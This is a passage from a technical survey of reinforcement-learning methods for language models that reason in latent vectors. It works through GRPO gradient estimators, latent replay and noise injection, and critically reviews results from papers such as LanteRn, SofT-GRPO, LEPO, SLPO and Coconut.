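Every answer in a group follows from the same latent vectors, so GRPO never compares different lines of latent reasoning. The vectors change only when the weights change, and each update moves them slightly in a direction that makes the better sampled answers more likely.

Sending the signal back through the latent steps works poorly when the current vectors rarely lead to the right answer. If the right answer has a probability of 1%, a group of 64 samples contains no right answer 53% of the time. All the advantages are then zero, and no signal reaches the vectors. Sampling more answers makes it likelier that one is right, but they all still come from the same latent chain. Updates on other prompts may happen to improve the vectors, since all prompts share the same weights. Adding noise to the latent steps, the subject of the next section, makes the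 chains differ within a group.

### What survives when stored vectors replace the latent steps

*Latent Visual Reasoning* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about images, records the latent vectors during sampling and puts them back in the same positions during the update, a method called latent replay. Replay keeps GRPO's probability ratio stable because the text follows the same context under the old and new weights. In *LANTERN*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) adopted replay for LanteRn, a model that alternates between text and blocks of latent vectors when it reasons about an image. They write that gradients pass through the latent states by standard backpropagation, and that replay still lets them reach "the parameters responsible for producing latent states".

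If the stored vectors $\tilde z$ are constants, only one of the two terms in the total derivative remains:

$$\hat A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \tilde z) = \hat A\, \partial_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big|_{z = \tilde z}$$

The remaining term is substantial because the model uses the same weights to produce latent vectors and to process them. At each latent position, the transformer takes in the stored vector and computes the keys and values that later tokens read through attention. The weights behind these keys and values receive a gradient. But another stored vector replaces the hidden state at the top of the stack, which would have been the next latent vector, so the weights get no signal about how a different latent vector would have changed the answer. The claim about parameters is correct only because the weights are shared. A separate network that produced the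 latent vectors would receive no gradient, because none passes back through the vectors.

The remaining term can even point the wrong way. Suppose the latent number is $z = 2\theta$ and the model answers "8" to the pens question with probability $\sigma(z - \theta)$, which is 0.5 at $\theta = 0$. Raising $\theta$ makes "8" more likely, because $z - \theta = \theta$. But with a stored $\tilde z = 0$, the probability is $\sigma(-\theta)$, so an update that favours "8" lowers $\theta$. If it lowers $\theta$ to −0.1, the probability rises to 0.525 under replay, but falls to 0.475 when the model runs again with its own latent number, now −0.2. GRPO's clipping would not prevent this, because the ratio also uses the stored number. Real models may not behave this badly, but the example shows that replay does not guarantee improvement once the model regenerates its latents.

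An implementation could avoid the problem by using the stored vectors in the forward pass and the derivatives of a fresh latent run in the backward pass. Viveiros and colleagues describe recording and reinserting the vectors, but they don't describe taking derivatives from a fresh run. Replaying the vectors as constants would also be correct if they were sampled randomly and the loss included their log-probabilities, which would supply the missing term.

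Other methods let replay block the gradient and add a separate loss to compensate. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) keeps the saved vectors fixed during GRPO, but also regenerates one latent chain with gradients retained throughout. A loss on that second chain, based on evidence in the image, trains the latent steps without using the sampled answer's reward. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) marks its reinserted vectors as "detached, no gradient" and adds a loss that pulls newly computed latent vectors towards those of above-average runs and pushes them away from those of below-average ones.

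Deterministic latent steps don't need a probability distribution, as the previous section showed, although *Monet* (2025) argues that GRPO leaves latent reasoning "largely untrained" because latent vectors lack one. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) computes GRPO's ratio only at text positions while feeding real hidden states back into the model. The ratio at text positions is enough for the mixed estimator if the update recomputes the hidden states and keeps them attached to the computation graph.

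### LanteRn's results

LanteRn starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that reads images and text. Viveiros and colleagues first trained its latent vectors to match the image encoder's features for the relevant part of a picture. They then applied GRPO with eight latent vectors per block and four sampled responses per question, rewarding correct answers and use of the required format. They gave the same two-stage training to a comparison version that wrote its intermediate steps in ordinary tokens.

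| Benchmark | Original model | Text version, before RL | Text version, after RL | LanteRn, before RL | LanteRn, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisCoT | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Blink, object localisation | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Blink, relative position | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Viveiros and colleagues conclude that the latent states become useful for the task during reinforcement learning. The scores give limited support for this. On the first two benchmarks, reinforcement learning added 0.02 to both versions, so LanteRn already led in object localisation before that stage. LanteRn's largest gain, from 0.68 to 0.81 on relative position, only restored the original model's score, and the text version recovered nearly as much. The clearest evidence for latent reasoning is the relative-position part of V*, another benchmark, where they report 0.67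 for LanteRn and 0.57 for the text version after reinforcement learning.

None of these comparisons measures the benefit of sending a gradient through the latent vectors. That would require two runs that differ only in whether the gradient passes through them. If LanteRn's stored vectors were constants, its gains came from training the shared weights to use given vectors, and any improvement in the vectors was a side effect of that training.

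### Chess moves after silent thoughts

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) applied GRPO to a chess model with Coconut-style latent steps. The model feeds its hidden state back as input at four positions, then writes an explanation and a move. Kshirsagar argues that because the latent steps are deterministic, GRPO's gradient reaches only the words after them.

That does not follow from the mathematics, because ordinary backpropagation can pass through deterministic steps. If no gradient reached the thoughts, the software must have cut the path, for example by generating them with gradient recording switched off or by storing them as constants. The paper does not mention detaching the thoughts. Checking for a gradient at the four thought vectors after a single backward pass would settle the question, since there would be none if the path were cut.

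Kshirsagar began with the open model Qwen3-14B and trained a small set of additional weights on 12,002 chess positions with written explanations. The resulting model chose a legal move in 38% of 100 test positions. The next stages replaced sections of the explanation with two thoughts each. The model chose legal moves 46% of the time with two thoughts, 48% with four and 19% with six, so Kshirsagar stopped adding thoughts and applied GRPO to the version with four. An illegal move, an unreadable output or a false claim of checkmate earned −1. Other legal moves earned between 0 and 1, with lower scores for moves that the chess engine Stockfish judged further from the best move.

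After 150 updates, legality had risen from 48% to 61%, and false claims of checkmate had fallen from 19 to none. A version that reasoned in words reached 52% legality after 500 updates with the same reward. The latent model did not learn to play better chess. It chose Stockfish's top move in 9% of positions, about as often as a random legal move would. The gain in legality is also imprecise, because each figure comes from one training run and 100 positions and has a standard error of about 5 points. The trained model's legality was 58% in a second evaluation and 56.7% on 1,000 positions. Even so, the result contrasts with GRPO's failure to improve a Coconut-style mathematics model, discussed in a later section.

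To test whether the model relied on its thoughts, Kshirsagar measured the percentage of its moves that were legal, before and after reinforcement learning. One condition left the thoughts alone and five interfered with them.

| Thoughts | Before RL, 100 positions | After RL, 100 positions | After RL, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| Replaced by one fixed average vector | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
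| Replaced by random vectors of similar length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Removed, with padding tokens in their place | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Replaced by zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

Replacing the thoughts with a fixed vector or random noise had no detectable effect, even on 1,000 positions. Removing them caused a small but statistically significant drop of 2 points in the larger test. The thoughts also barely depended on the board. Across different positions, their average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.992 both before and after reinforcement learning.

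Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption without making it use the content of its thoughts. The evidence for robustness is weaker than the evidence about content. With zeros in place of the thoughts, the model kept a significantly larger share of its legal moves after training than before, but it lost slightly more of them in absolute terms (49 versus 47).

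These tests don't show whether a gradient reached the thoughts. The similarity scores compare one board with another, so they would stay the same if training had moved all the thoughts together. If replacing a thought hardly changes the move, the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to that thought is probably small, so even an intact path might have carried little signal. This may be specific to the chess model. Kshirsagar compares it with the mathematics model in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, where random vectors of matched length lowered accuracy by 9.5 points on problems that the model had solved using latent steps.

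Kshirsagar also tried to let reinforcement learning gradients reach the thoughts. At each thought position, this variant keeps the 20 most probable tokens, divides their scores by 4 to bring them closer together, and adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The token with the highest noisy score becomes the next input. The backward pass computes gradients as if the model had used a smooth mixture of the 20 tokens. With settings less sensitive to noise, the model had almost always chosen the same token, and with more sensitive settings it had produced incoherent text.

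The variant started at 44% legality because the model had learned to receive hidden states and now received token embeddings. After 150 updates it reached 50%, a gain of 6 points, while the deterministic version gained 13. It still made 15 false claims of checkmate. Kshirsagar presents this as further evidence that thought content does not help, but acknowledges that the gradient is biased and that this kind of training may be harder. The variant also changes the input to each thought position, adds randomness and alters the gradient at the same time. A cleaner test would keep the original hidden-state thoughts and compare attached with detached training.

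### Adjusting latent vectors while the weights stay fixed

In both of these experiments, one set of weights produces the latent vectors and writes the answer, so an improvement might have nothing to do with the vectors. GradCuit, the method from Yu and colleagues described in the previous section, instead keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts only a few vectors for each question, so any improvement over the unadjusted model must come through those vectors.

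The method adds a fixed phrase to the prompt telling the model to solve the problem step by step. Halfway up the network, it adds an adjustable offset, initially zero, to the phrase's hidden states. The model writes a response and scores its own final answer to produce the reward. The method then holds the response fixed, computes each token's log-probability, and sends the reward-weighted gradient back to the offset. The gradient crosses only the upper half of the network and doesn't pass through a chain of latent steps, because the offset vectors are free parameters rather than outputs of earlier steps. The first response comes from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but the score-function estimator assumes a random draw, so the first update is not an unbiased estimate of the expected reward's gradient.

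The method's accuracy averaged 64.5% over five models, three benchmarks and two answer formats, compared with 57.9% for ordinary chain of thought and 62.1% for the best competing method. Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using one answer format. Accuracy was 60.5% for ordinary chain of thought, 62.0% with the fixed phrase alone, 64.2% with random changes to its vectors and 66.6% with the gradient. The gradient beat random changes in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other. The learning signal from the answer therefore added about 2.4 points in this setting, where the reward came from the model's own judgement.

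The choice of layer also mattered. On one of the models, inserting the vectors between a quarter and a half of the way up the network worked best. Inserting them among the input embeddings generally did worse. Inserting them three-quarters of the way up brought no further gain and sometimes did harm, even though the gradient then had fewer layers to cross. The tokens whose log-probabilities were most sensitive to the vectors were connecting words such as "because" and "therefore". GradCuit never changes the model's weights, so it has to repeat the whole search for each question.

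## Adding noise and choices to the latent steps so they can be reinforced

Adding random noise to each latent step gives each answer in a group its own chain of latent vectors, so a trainer can compare different chains. The noise also gives each vector a probability density, so the trainer can reinforce the vector much as GRPO reinforces a token.

Scoring the density of the noisy latent steps applies the score-function estimator at each of them as well as at the answer, so training relies on that estimator more than before. It still doesn't provide a derivative of the reward with respect to the latent steps. A trainer can explore without scoring the density by adding the same noise and backpropagating through the vectors.

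### Reinforcing a vector through its density

As described earlier, Butt and colleagues feed back $\tilde z = z + s\epsilon$, where $z$ is the noiseless soft token, $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $s$ sets its size. Up to a constant, the log-density of the noisy vector is $-\lVert \tilde z - z \rVert^2 / 2s^2$, and its gradient with respect to the noiseless vector is

$$\nabla_z \log p(\tilde z \mid z) = \frac{\tilde z - z}{s^2} = \frac{\epsilon}{s}$$

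The trainer multiplies this by the answer's advantage $\hat A$, so the learning signal at the vector is $\hat A\,\epsilon/s$. This signal contains only the sampled noise and how good the answer was. It has no information about how the answer depends on the vector, so the method finds useful directions by trial and error.

The log-density of a whole chain is the sum of the log-densities of its steps, each conditioned on the noisy vectors before it. Those vectors are random draws, so the trainer can store them and treat them as constants. The transformer then computes all the noiseless vectors in one parallel pass, as it does for a written chain of thought. Latent replay gives a correct gradient here because the loss includes the log-density. Replay let Butt and colleagues train with up to 512 latent steps, whereas Coconut used six.

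### The same noise with a smaller variance

The alternative described earlier is to hold $\epsilon$ fixed and backpropagate the answer's log-probability through $\tilde z$, which is the mixed estimator applied to a noisy chain. The model samples the same chains with either method, so it explores just as widely.

Integration by parts shows why the two estimators agree on average. If $f(\tilde z)$ is the expected reward once the noisy vector is fixed, then for each coordinate

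$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(z + s\epsilon)\,\epsilon/s\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f'(z + s\epsilon)\big]$$

The left side is the average of the noise-density estimate, and the right side is the derivative that the mixed estimator approximates.

The noise-density and mixed estimates have very different variances. In the two-answer example, the model answers "8" with probability 0.2. Suppose we add noise with $s = 0.33$ to the latent number $z$ and keep the baseline at 0.2. The noise-density estimate of the gradient with respect to $z$ is $(R - 0.2)\,\epsilon/0.33$. The mixed estimate is $(R - 0.2)(R - \sigma(\tilde z))$, because the log-probability of "8" has slope $1 - \sigma(\tilde z)$ and that of "6" has slope $-\sigma(\tilde z)$.

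| Estimator | Average | Variance | Answers needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise density | 0.160 | 1.53 | about 5,900 |
| Mixed, with the same noise | 0.160 | 0.056 | about 220 |
| Mixed, without noise | 0.160 | 0.058 | 225 |

The noise-density estimate needs about 27 times as many answers for the same precision. Smaller noise makes this worse, since the variance grows roughly as $1/s^2$ and reaches 16 at $s = 0.1$. Extra coordinates also add variance, and real latent vectors have thousands of them. If the model had a second latent number with no effect on the answer, the mixed estimator would return exactly zero for it every time, but the noise-density estimate would have a variance of about 1.5.

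The noise-density estimate could do better in a long chain, where the mixed estimator's gradient can explode. If each step amplified a change by just 5%, the change would grow about 500-fold over 128 steps. The noise-density estimate avoids this because it treats the earlier noisy vectors as constants. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that one could optimise the noiseless chain by backpropagating through all its steps, but they set this aside because of "technical and memory challenges". With noise, each sampled answer has its own latent chain, so a group of 32 answers would need 32 separate backward passes through the latent steps. No published comparison described here holds the noise fixed and varies only the estimator.

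### What Butt and colleagues found

Butt and colleagues trained three small open models on mathematics problems in three ways. The first used ordinary sampled tokens. The second used soft tokens with added noise, where $s$ was set to about a third of the typical size of a token embedding. The third, which they called "fuzzy", added the same noise but lowered the softmax temperature to 0.0001, so the weighted average was almost always the embedding of a single token. Each update used two prompts with 32 sampled answers each, and the baseline for an answer was the average reward of the other 31.

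They then tested every model with both ordinary tokens and latent steps. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@32 is the percentage it solves at least once in 32 attempts. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@32 on MATH-500, with ordinary tokens at test time. For pass@1, the model always took the most probable token.

| Model and training problems | Before training | Ordinary tokens | Fuzzy | Soft |
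|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.6 / 78.1 | 46.5 / 83.3 | 44.7 / 80.6 |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 38.0 / 82.0 | 34.6 / 72.4 | 42.6 / 83.2 | 43.5 / 84.8 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 83.9 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 84.4 |

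They describe pass@1 as broadly comparable across the three kinds of training. That seems to overstate how well soft training did on this benchmark, where it scored 4 to 5 points below ordinary training whenever the training problems came from MATH or DeepScaleR. The noisy methods did better than ordinary training when the training problems came from GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, because ordinary training on those problems hurt performance on harder ones.

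Noise has a clearer advantage in the pass@32 results, but much of it arises because ordinary training usually lowered pass@32 relative to the untrained model. Fuzzy and soft training changed it by between −1.4 and +4.1 points. All the pass@32 runs with ordinary tokens used a sampling temperature of 1. Ordinary training had made those models more certain of each token, so their outputs varied less at that temperature, and a higher temperature might have recovered some of the difference.

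Two findings suggest that the latent vectors themselves were not the main benefit. Models trained with noisy latent steps generally did best when they reasoned in ordinary tokens at test time, and using latent steps at test time brought no gain. Fuzzy training also worked about as well as soft training, although its steps hardly mixed tokens.

When the average is almost always one token's embedding, as in the fuzzy result, a small change in the weights doesn't move the noiseless vector unless two tokens have nearly equal scores, so the log-density term has almost no gradient at most steps. Some of the learning may have come instead from the answer's log-probability, which trains the shared weights that process the stored vectors. The ablations vary the temperature and the noise's size and position, but none removes the log-density term.

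These ablations partly fit the variance argument. Performance on GSM8K held up for noise between a tenth of the embedding size and the full size, but fell below that of the untrained model at three times the embedding size. Adding noise to the scores of every token in the vocabulary also left the model worse than before training. Butt and colleagues suggest that this noise may have too many dimensions for the signal to stand out, and restricting it to the five highest scores allowed some learning. But noise on the final hidden state also failed, and in Llama models that state has as many coordinates as an embedding, so dimension can't be the whole explanation.

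### Gumbel noise and two meanings of "reparameterisation"

Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, add noise to the token probabilities instead of the averaged embedding. They draw a number $\epsilon_i$ from a Gumbel distribution for each candidate token $i$ and add it to the token's log-probability:

$$g_i = \log p_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad y = \mathrm{softmax}(g/\tau_g), \qquad \tilde z = \sum_i y_i\, e(i)$$

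Choosing the token with the highest $g_i$ would be equivalent to sampling from $p$. The softmax replaces that choice with a mixture of tokens, which gets closer to a single token as the temperature $\tau_g$ falls. Zheng and colleagues use $\tau_g = 0.1$. At that temperature, if there are only two tokens and one has a noisy score 0.3 higher than the other, it gets 95% of the weight. The result is always a mixture of real token embeddings, unlike a vector with Gaussian noise.

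They call their update a "Gumbel reparameterization trick", which suggests a pathwise gradient. A pathwise method would hold the noise fixed and differentiate the answer's log-probability through the soft tokens. SofT-GRPO stores the noisy scores $g_i$ and the mixtures, holds them fixed, and differentiates the log-density of the scores:

$$\log p(g) = \sum_i \big[-(g_i - \log p_i) - e^{-(g_i - \log p_i)}\big]$$

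The advantage then multiplies the gradient of this quantity, so SofT-GRPO uses the score-function estimator. Zheng and colleagues describe the noise as the action being reinforced and its conversion into a soft token as part of the environment. Strictly, the action has to be the noisy score $g_i$, because the noise $\epsilon_i$ comes from a fixed distribution whose density has no gradient with respect to the weights. The chess model's Gumbel variant instead sent a biased gradient back through its noisy choices.

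For the weights that produced the sample, the gradient simplifies to

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(g) = \sum_i (1 - e^{-\epsilon_i})\, \nabla_\theta \log p_i$$

Every candidate token contributes to the gradient, whereas in ordinary GRPO only the sampled token does. Zheng and colleagues present this as an advantage, but it also adds noise, because each coefficient $1 - e^{-\epsilon_i}$ has mean 0 and variance 1 however improbable its token is. If one of five candidates has a probability of 1%, the gradient with respect to its score before the softmax has a variance of about 0.98, compared with 0.01 for ordinary sampling. Restricting each step to the five most probable tokens, as Zheng and colleagues do, limits this noise.

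They criticize Gaussian noise because different token mixtures can produce the same embedding, and because a noisy embedding almost never corresponds to any mixture of a few tokens. Neither fact makes the Gaussian gradient wrong, because the estimator requires only the density of the vector the model used. The second is still a practical concern, since the model receives inputs unlike any in its earlier training.

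Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, SofT-GRPO beat GRPO with ordinary tokens by 0.13 percentage points on pass@1 and by 2.19 points on pass@32. It took two to three times as long to train. On the smallest model, SofT-GRPO kept its lead when Zheng and colleagues varied GRPO's temperature from 0.6 to 1.4, so a badly chosen temperature doesn't seem to explain the lead on that model.

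The evidence that Gumbel noise beats Gaussian noise is weaker. Zheng and colleagues used Butt and colleagues' published scores for latent steps at test time, which was not the best setting. Pass@32 on MATH-500 in that setting is 77.9%, against 83.4% for SofT-GRPO, but the fuzzy model trained on the same problems reached 83.3% with ordinary tokens at test time. Within their own system, Zheng and colleagues found that Gaussian noise on the token probabilities gave an average pass@1 of 53.8%, compared with 61.4% for Gumbel noise, but this is a different place to add the noise.

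Training collapsed when $\tau_g$ was raised to 0.25 or when the least probable candidates were kept. The paper attributes this to soft tokens drifting outside the space of inputs the model can handle. The method therefore works best when its soft tokens are close to ordinary ones.

### What the other methods reinforce

Several other methods also multiply an advantage by a score for the latent steps, but the score is not always the log-density of what the model sampled. The table omits GRPO's clipping and its division by the standard deviation, which affect all of these methods similarly.

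| Method | Source of randomness | What the advantage multiplies at a latent step | Does it follow the expected reward's gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SofT-GRPO | Gumbel noise | Log-density of the noisy scores | Yes, for a fixed set of candidate tokens |
| LEPO | Gumbel noise | Agreement between the sampled mixture and the model's probabilities | Only as the mixture approaches a single token |
| SLPO | Dropout | Log-density under a fitted Gaussian | Approximately |
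| LaDi-RL | Gaussian noise in denoising | Log-density of each denoising step | Yes, if the density includes every influence on the sample |
| HRPO | A sampled token mixed with a latent vector | Log-probability of the token | Yes, if the latent part stays attached |

*LEPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of Gumbel mixture $y$ as SofT-GRPO but multiplies the advantage by $\sum_k y_k \log p_k$. This treats the sampled mixture as a soft label that the model is trained to match. If the mixture contained only one token, the expression would be that token's log-probability and the gradient would be correct. At the temperatures LEPO uses, the expression is only a substitute, which Zhou and colleagues call a "soft surrogate objective".

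The difference can bias the update even when every answer earns the same reward. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the temperature is 0.5. The first token's share of the mixture averages 0.23, so an update without a baseline would raise that token's probability. GRPO's group average cancels this error at the first latent step, where every sample starts from the same probabilities, but not necessarily at later steps.

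Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3% pass@1 across six mathematics benchmarks with LEPO, compared with 43.5% with GRPO. The model took 64 latent steps and then wrote the rest of its response in tokens. Responses ran to around a thousand tokens during training, so most of the reasoning was still written. Zhou and colleagues chose the number of latent steps and the temperature by testing settings on MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks, which may have inflated the results on that benchmark.

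Zhou and colleagues also compared LEPO with a version that used deterministic latent steps, where reinforcement learning scored only the answer. That version averaged 42.8% on pass@1 and 62.1% on pass@32, against 45.3% and 69.5% for LEPO. The larger loss on pass@32 suggests that varied latent chains help a model find more solutions, but it doesn't show that a latent score is needed to train those chains. Testing a version that used the same Gumbel noise but backpropagated the answer's signal through the mixtures would separate the effect of exploration from that of the estimator.

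Zhou and colleagues describe HRPO, from *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), as getting its randomness by mixing sampled tokens with latent vectors at each step. It does not need a density over vectors because a sampled token already has a log-probability. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, HRPO averaged 40.0% on pass@1, below both GRPO and LEPO, although as competitors they may not have used its best settings.

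SLPO, the method of You and colleagues, fits a Gaussian to several dropout runs (four by default) and scores each latent vector under it. The gradient passes through the fitted mean and variance but not through the sampled vector, so You and colleagues describe it as the gradient of a surrogate objective. The seed replay in *Dropout-GRPO* shows that dropout doesn't require this approximation.

SLPO improved pass@8 and pass@16 in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its largest gain was on a Coconut model built on Llama 1B, where pass@8 on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 45.0% to 57.1%. For a stronger latent model of the same size, average pass@8 rose only from 59.1% to 59.9%. These scores all come from runs with dropout on, as in training. With dropout off, the stronger model's average accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, so some of the improvement may come from better tolerance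 of dropout.

*LaDi-RL* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates the whole latent chain at once. The model starts with a block of random vectors and removes noise over about ten steps. Each step computes a mean and adds a little fresh Gaussian noise, so its density is known and GRPO can score it exactly. However, the method also pushes the samples in a group away from each other to keep their reasoning varied. The published density formula depends only on the question and the previous state, so the gradient is biased unless the implementation also accounts for this push.

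Kang and colleagues sample several answers from each latent block and score the block by the average reward of those answers. This makes each block's reward less noisy, but it doesn't necessarily improve the gradient for a fixed number of answers. In the two-answer example with noise of 0.33, eight answers from one noisy latent give a noise-density estimate with a variance of 0.24, while eight answers from separate latents give 0.19 because they also average over the noise in the latents. Reusing a block makes more sense when generating blocks takes a lot of compute, and it also lets the trainer compare different texts written from the same reasoning.

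LaDi-RL improved pass@1 over token-level reinforcement learning by 9.4 percentage points on code and 5.7 on mathematics. These are the largest gains over ordinary reinforcement learning among these methods, but the models compared differ in architecture and earlier training as well as in the estimator.

### Choosing when to think, write or use a tool

So far, the latent steps have come in one block with its length fixed in advance or set by a simple rule. A model might also choose when to switch between vectors and text, or stop to call a calculator. Each sampled choice is another random draw before the answer, and Theorem 1 requires its log-probability in the gradient:

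$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\Big(\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c_k \mid \text{history}) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid \text{history})\Big)\Big]$$

Here $c_k$ is the $k$-th choice, and the history includes the latent vectors before it. If these vectors are deterministic and attached to the computation graph, backpropagation carries gradients from later choices and the answer back through them.

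Suppose the model can answer the pens question immediately, with a 20% chance of being right, or take six latent steps first, with a 60% chance. If it chooses the latent steps half the time, its expected reward is 0.4, and the gradient of that reward with respect to the score behind the choice is $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, where the first factor is the difference between the two chances of being right. Backpropagation from the answer holds the choice fixed, so it gives zero for this score, and all of the 0.1 comes from the log-probability of the choice.

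SLPO handles the choice of when to stop in this way. After latent step $t$, a small added output gives a probability $\rho_t$ of stopping, so the probability that the chain has exactly $t$ steps is

$$P(T = t) = \rho_t \prod_{k<t} (1 - \rho_k)$$

You et al. first train this output to favour lengths that lead to correct answers, then include $\log P(T = t)$ in the reinforcement learning loss. With a maximum of 12 steps, their best model used 5.79 on average. At inference, the model stops as soon as $\rho_t$ passes a threshold, whereas the loss treats the stopping step as random.

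A fixed stopping rule can introduce a small error even during training. Butt and colleagues end the latent steps when the most probable token at each position spells out "The final answer is:". Those tokens depend on both the weights and the stored noisy vectors. A small change in the weights can therefore change the probability of stopping at a given point from zero to one, which violates an assumption of the score-function estimator. The effect is probably small if the model is confident when it reaches that phrase. The ordinary-token version avoids this error because its stopping rule depends only on tokens the model has already sampled.

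A tool call adds a boundary on each side of the tool. Suppose the model runs some latent steps, writes "12 / 3 * 2" to a calculator, receives "8", and runs more latent steps before answering. The model samples the call's tokens, so their log-probability belongs in the sum. The calculator's output doesn't belong there, because its distribution given the call doesn't depend on the model's weights. Including it would train the model to predict the calculator's output instead of using it.

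No derivative passes from a tool's output back to the tool call, even if the tool computes a smooth function, because the tool receives sampled text. The earlier latent steps can still receive gradients through the call's log-probability and through later tokens that attend to those steps.

Each extra choice, even one that turns out not to matter, also adds variance, because the final reward multiplies the log-probability of every choice. A trainer can reduce this variance by using a separate baseline for each choice, estimated from the information available just before it. For the calculator call, the baseline could be the average reward of several attempts that start from the same latent vectors, some with the tool and some without.

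## Differentiating the expected reward without sampling an answer

Every method so far samples an answer and then scores it. If a trainer can list the possible answers and knows the reward for each, it can compute the expected reward without sampling. The expected reward is a differentiable function of the latent vectors, so backpropagation gives its exact gradient. A trainer needs the score-function estimator, or a continuous approximation of the answer, only when there are too many answers to list or the rewards are unknown.

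### Adding up the answers

With latent vectors $z(\theta)$, the expected reward and its gradient are

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z(\theta))\, R(y), \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z(\theta))$$

In the two-answer example, "8" has probability $\sigma(z) = 0.2$ and is the only rewarded answer, so the sum is $J = \sigma(z)$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, with no sampling error. The score-function estimates average to the same number, but reaching a standard error of 10% took 225 sampled answers, even with a baseline.

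This is consistent with the theorem of Schulman and colleagues. The graph no longer contains a random draw, so the weights affect the expected reward only through deterministic nodes, and the theorem gives the ordinary derivative. The scorer still doesn't need to be differentiable, because each $R(y)$ enters the sum as a fixed number.

When every answer is a single token, such as a multiple-choice letter or a digit, one pass through the model gives the probability of every answer. Longer answers each need their own pass, although they can share one latent chain. The trainer can skip any answer whose reward is zero. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the gradient unchanged, so if almost all answers earn −1, the trainer can add 1 to every reward and skip those answers.

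Exact summation also helps when correct answers are rare. A group of samples can easily miss a correct answer whose probability is 1%, but the exact derivative with respect to $z$ is always 0.0099. This gradient still only gives a direction for small changes to the current latent vectors.

With only a partial list of answers, the trainer can still sum exactly over those listed and use the score-function estimator for the rest, which keeps the gradient correct on average. If the listed answers hold 95% of the probability, a sampled answer contributes to the estimate only 5% of the time.

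### One known answer

Many datasets supply one reference answer $y^*$ for each question. If an exact match earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the sum has a single term:

$$J(\theta) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z(\theta))$$

The gradient of the reference answer's probability is therefore the gradient of the expected exact-match reward.

Trainers often maximise the log-probability instead, whose gradient is $\nabla \pi / \pi$. For a single question, the two gradients point the same way and differ only in size. In the two-answer example, the derivative with respect to $z$ is 0.8 for the log-probability and 0.16 for the probability.

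The difference matters when the same weights are trained on many questions. Suppose the model gives the right answer to one question with probability 0.01 and to another with probability 0.9. The derivatives of the probabilities are 0.0099 and 0.09, so the easier question has about nine times as much influence. The derivatives of the log-probabilities are 0.99 and 0.1, so the harder question has about ten times as much.

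The two objectives can also rank models differently. For example, one model might answer two questions correctly with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.45. The first model has the higher total expected reward (1.0 against 0.9), but the second has the higher total log-probability (−1.60 against −2.41).

### Coconut's loss as a reward

Hao and colleagues trained Coconut to minimise the negative log-probability of the text after the latent steps. With the sign reversed, this is a reward:

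$$R(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z(\theta))$$

In the last stage of its mathematics training, Coconut removed all the written reasoning, so $y^*$ was the answer. In earlier stages, $y^*$ also included the remaining written steps. The dataset supplied the text and the latent vectors stayed attached to the computation graph, so backpropagation computed the exact gradient of this reward through every latent step. Coconut's supervised training therefore already uses a pathwise gradient of a likelihood reward. That reward is the model's own probability of the dataset's text, with no external scorer.

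Coconut's results also show that an exact gradient isn't enough. Hao and colleagues compared the staged training with training in the final stage from the start, using GPT-2, a small older model. On GSM8K, the staged version answered 34.1% of questions correctly, the direct version 14.4%, and a model trained on questions and answers with no reasoning 16.5%. On ProsQA, a logic task that requires planning, the corresponding figures were 97.0%, 76.1% and 76.7%.

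Both versions of Coconut used exact gradients for the text they were trained on, so noise from sampling answers cannot explain why the direct version failed. The gradient seems to have been able to refine useful latent reasoning, but not to find it without the written steps as a guide. Larger models might need less guidance, but removing sampling noise from the answer doesn't solve the whole problem.

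The reference text can be the question instead of an answer, as in ReLAT, which Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* For each test question, the model produces 16 soft tokens and computes the probability of the question given only those tokens. Backpropagation sends the gradient of the question's log-probability through the soft tokens to a small set of temporary weights. After 16 updates, the adapted model answers the question, and ReLAT then discards the temporary weights.

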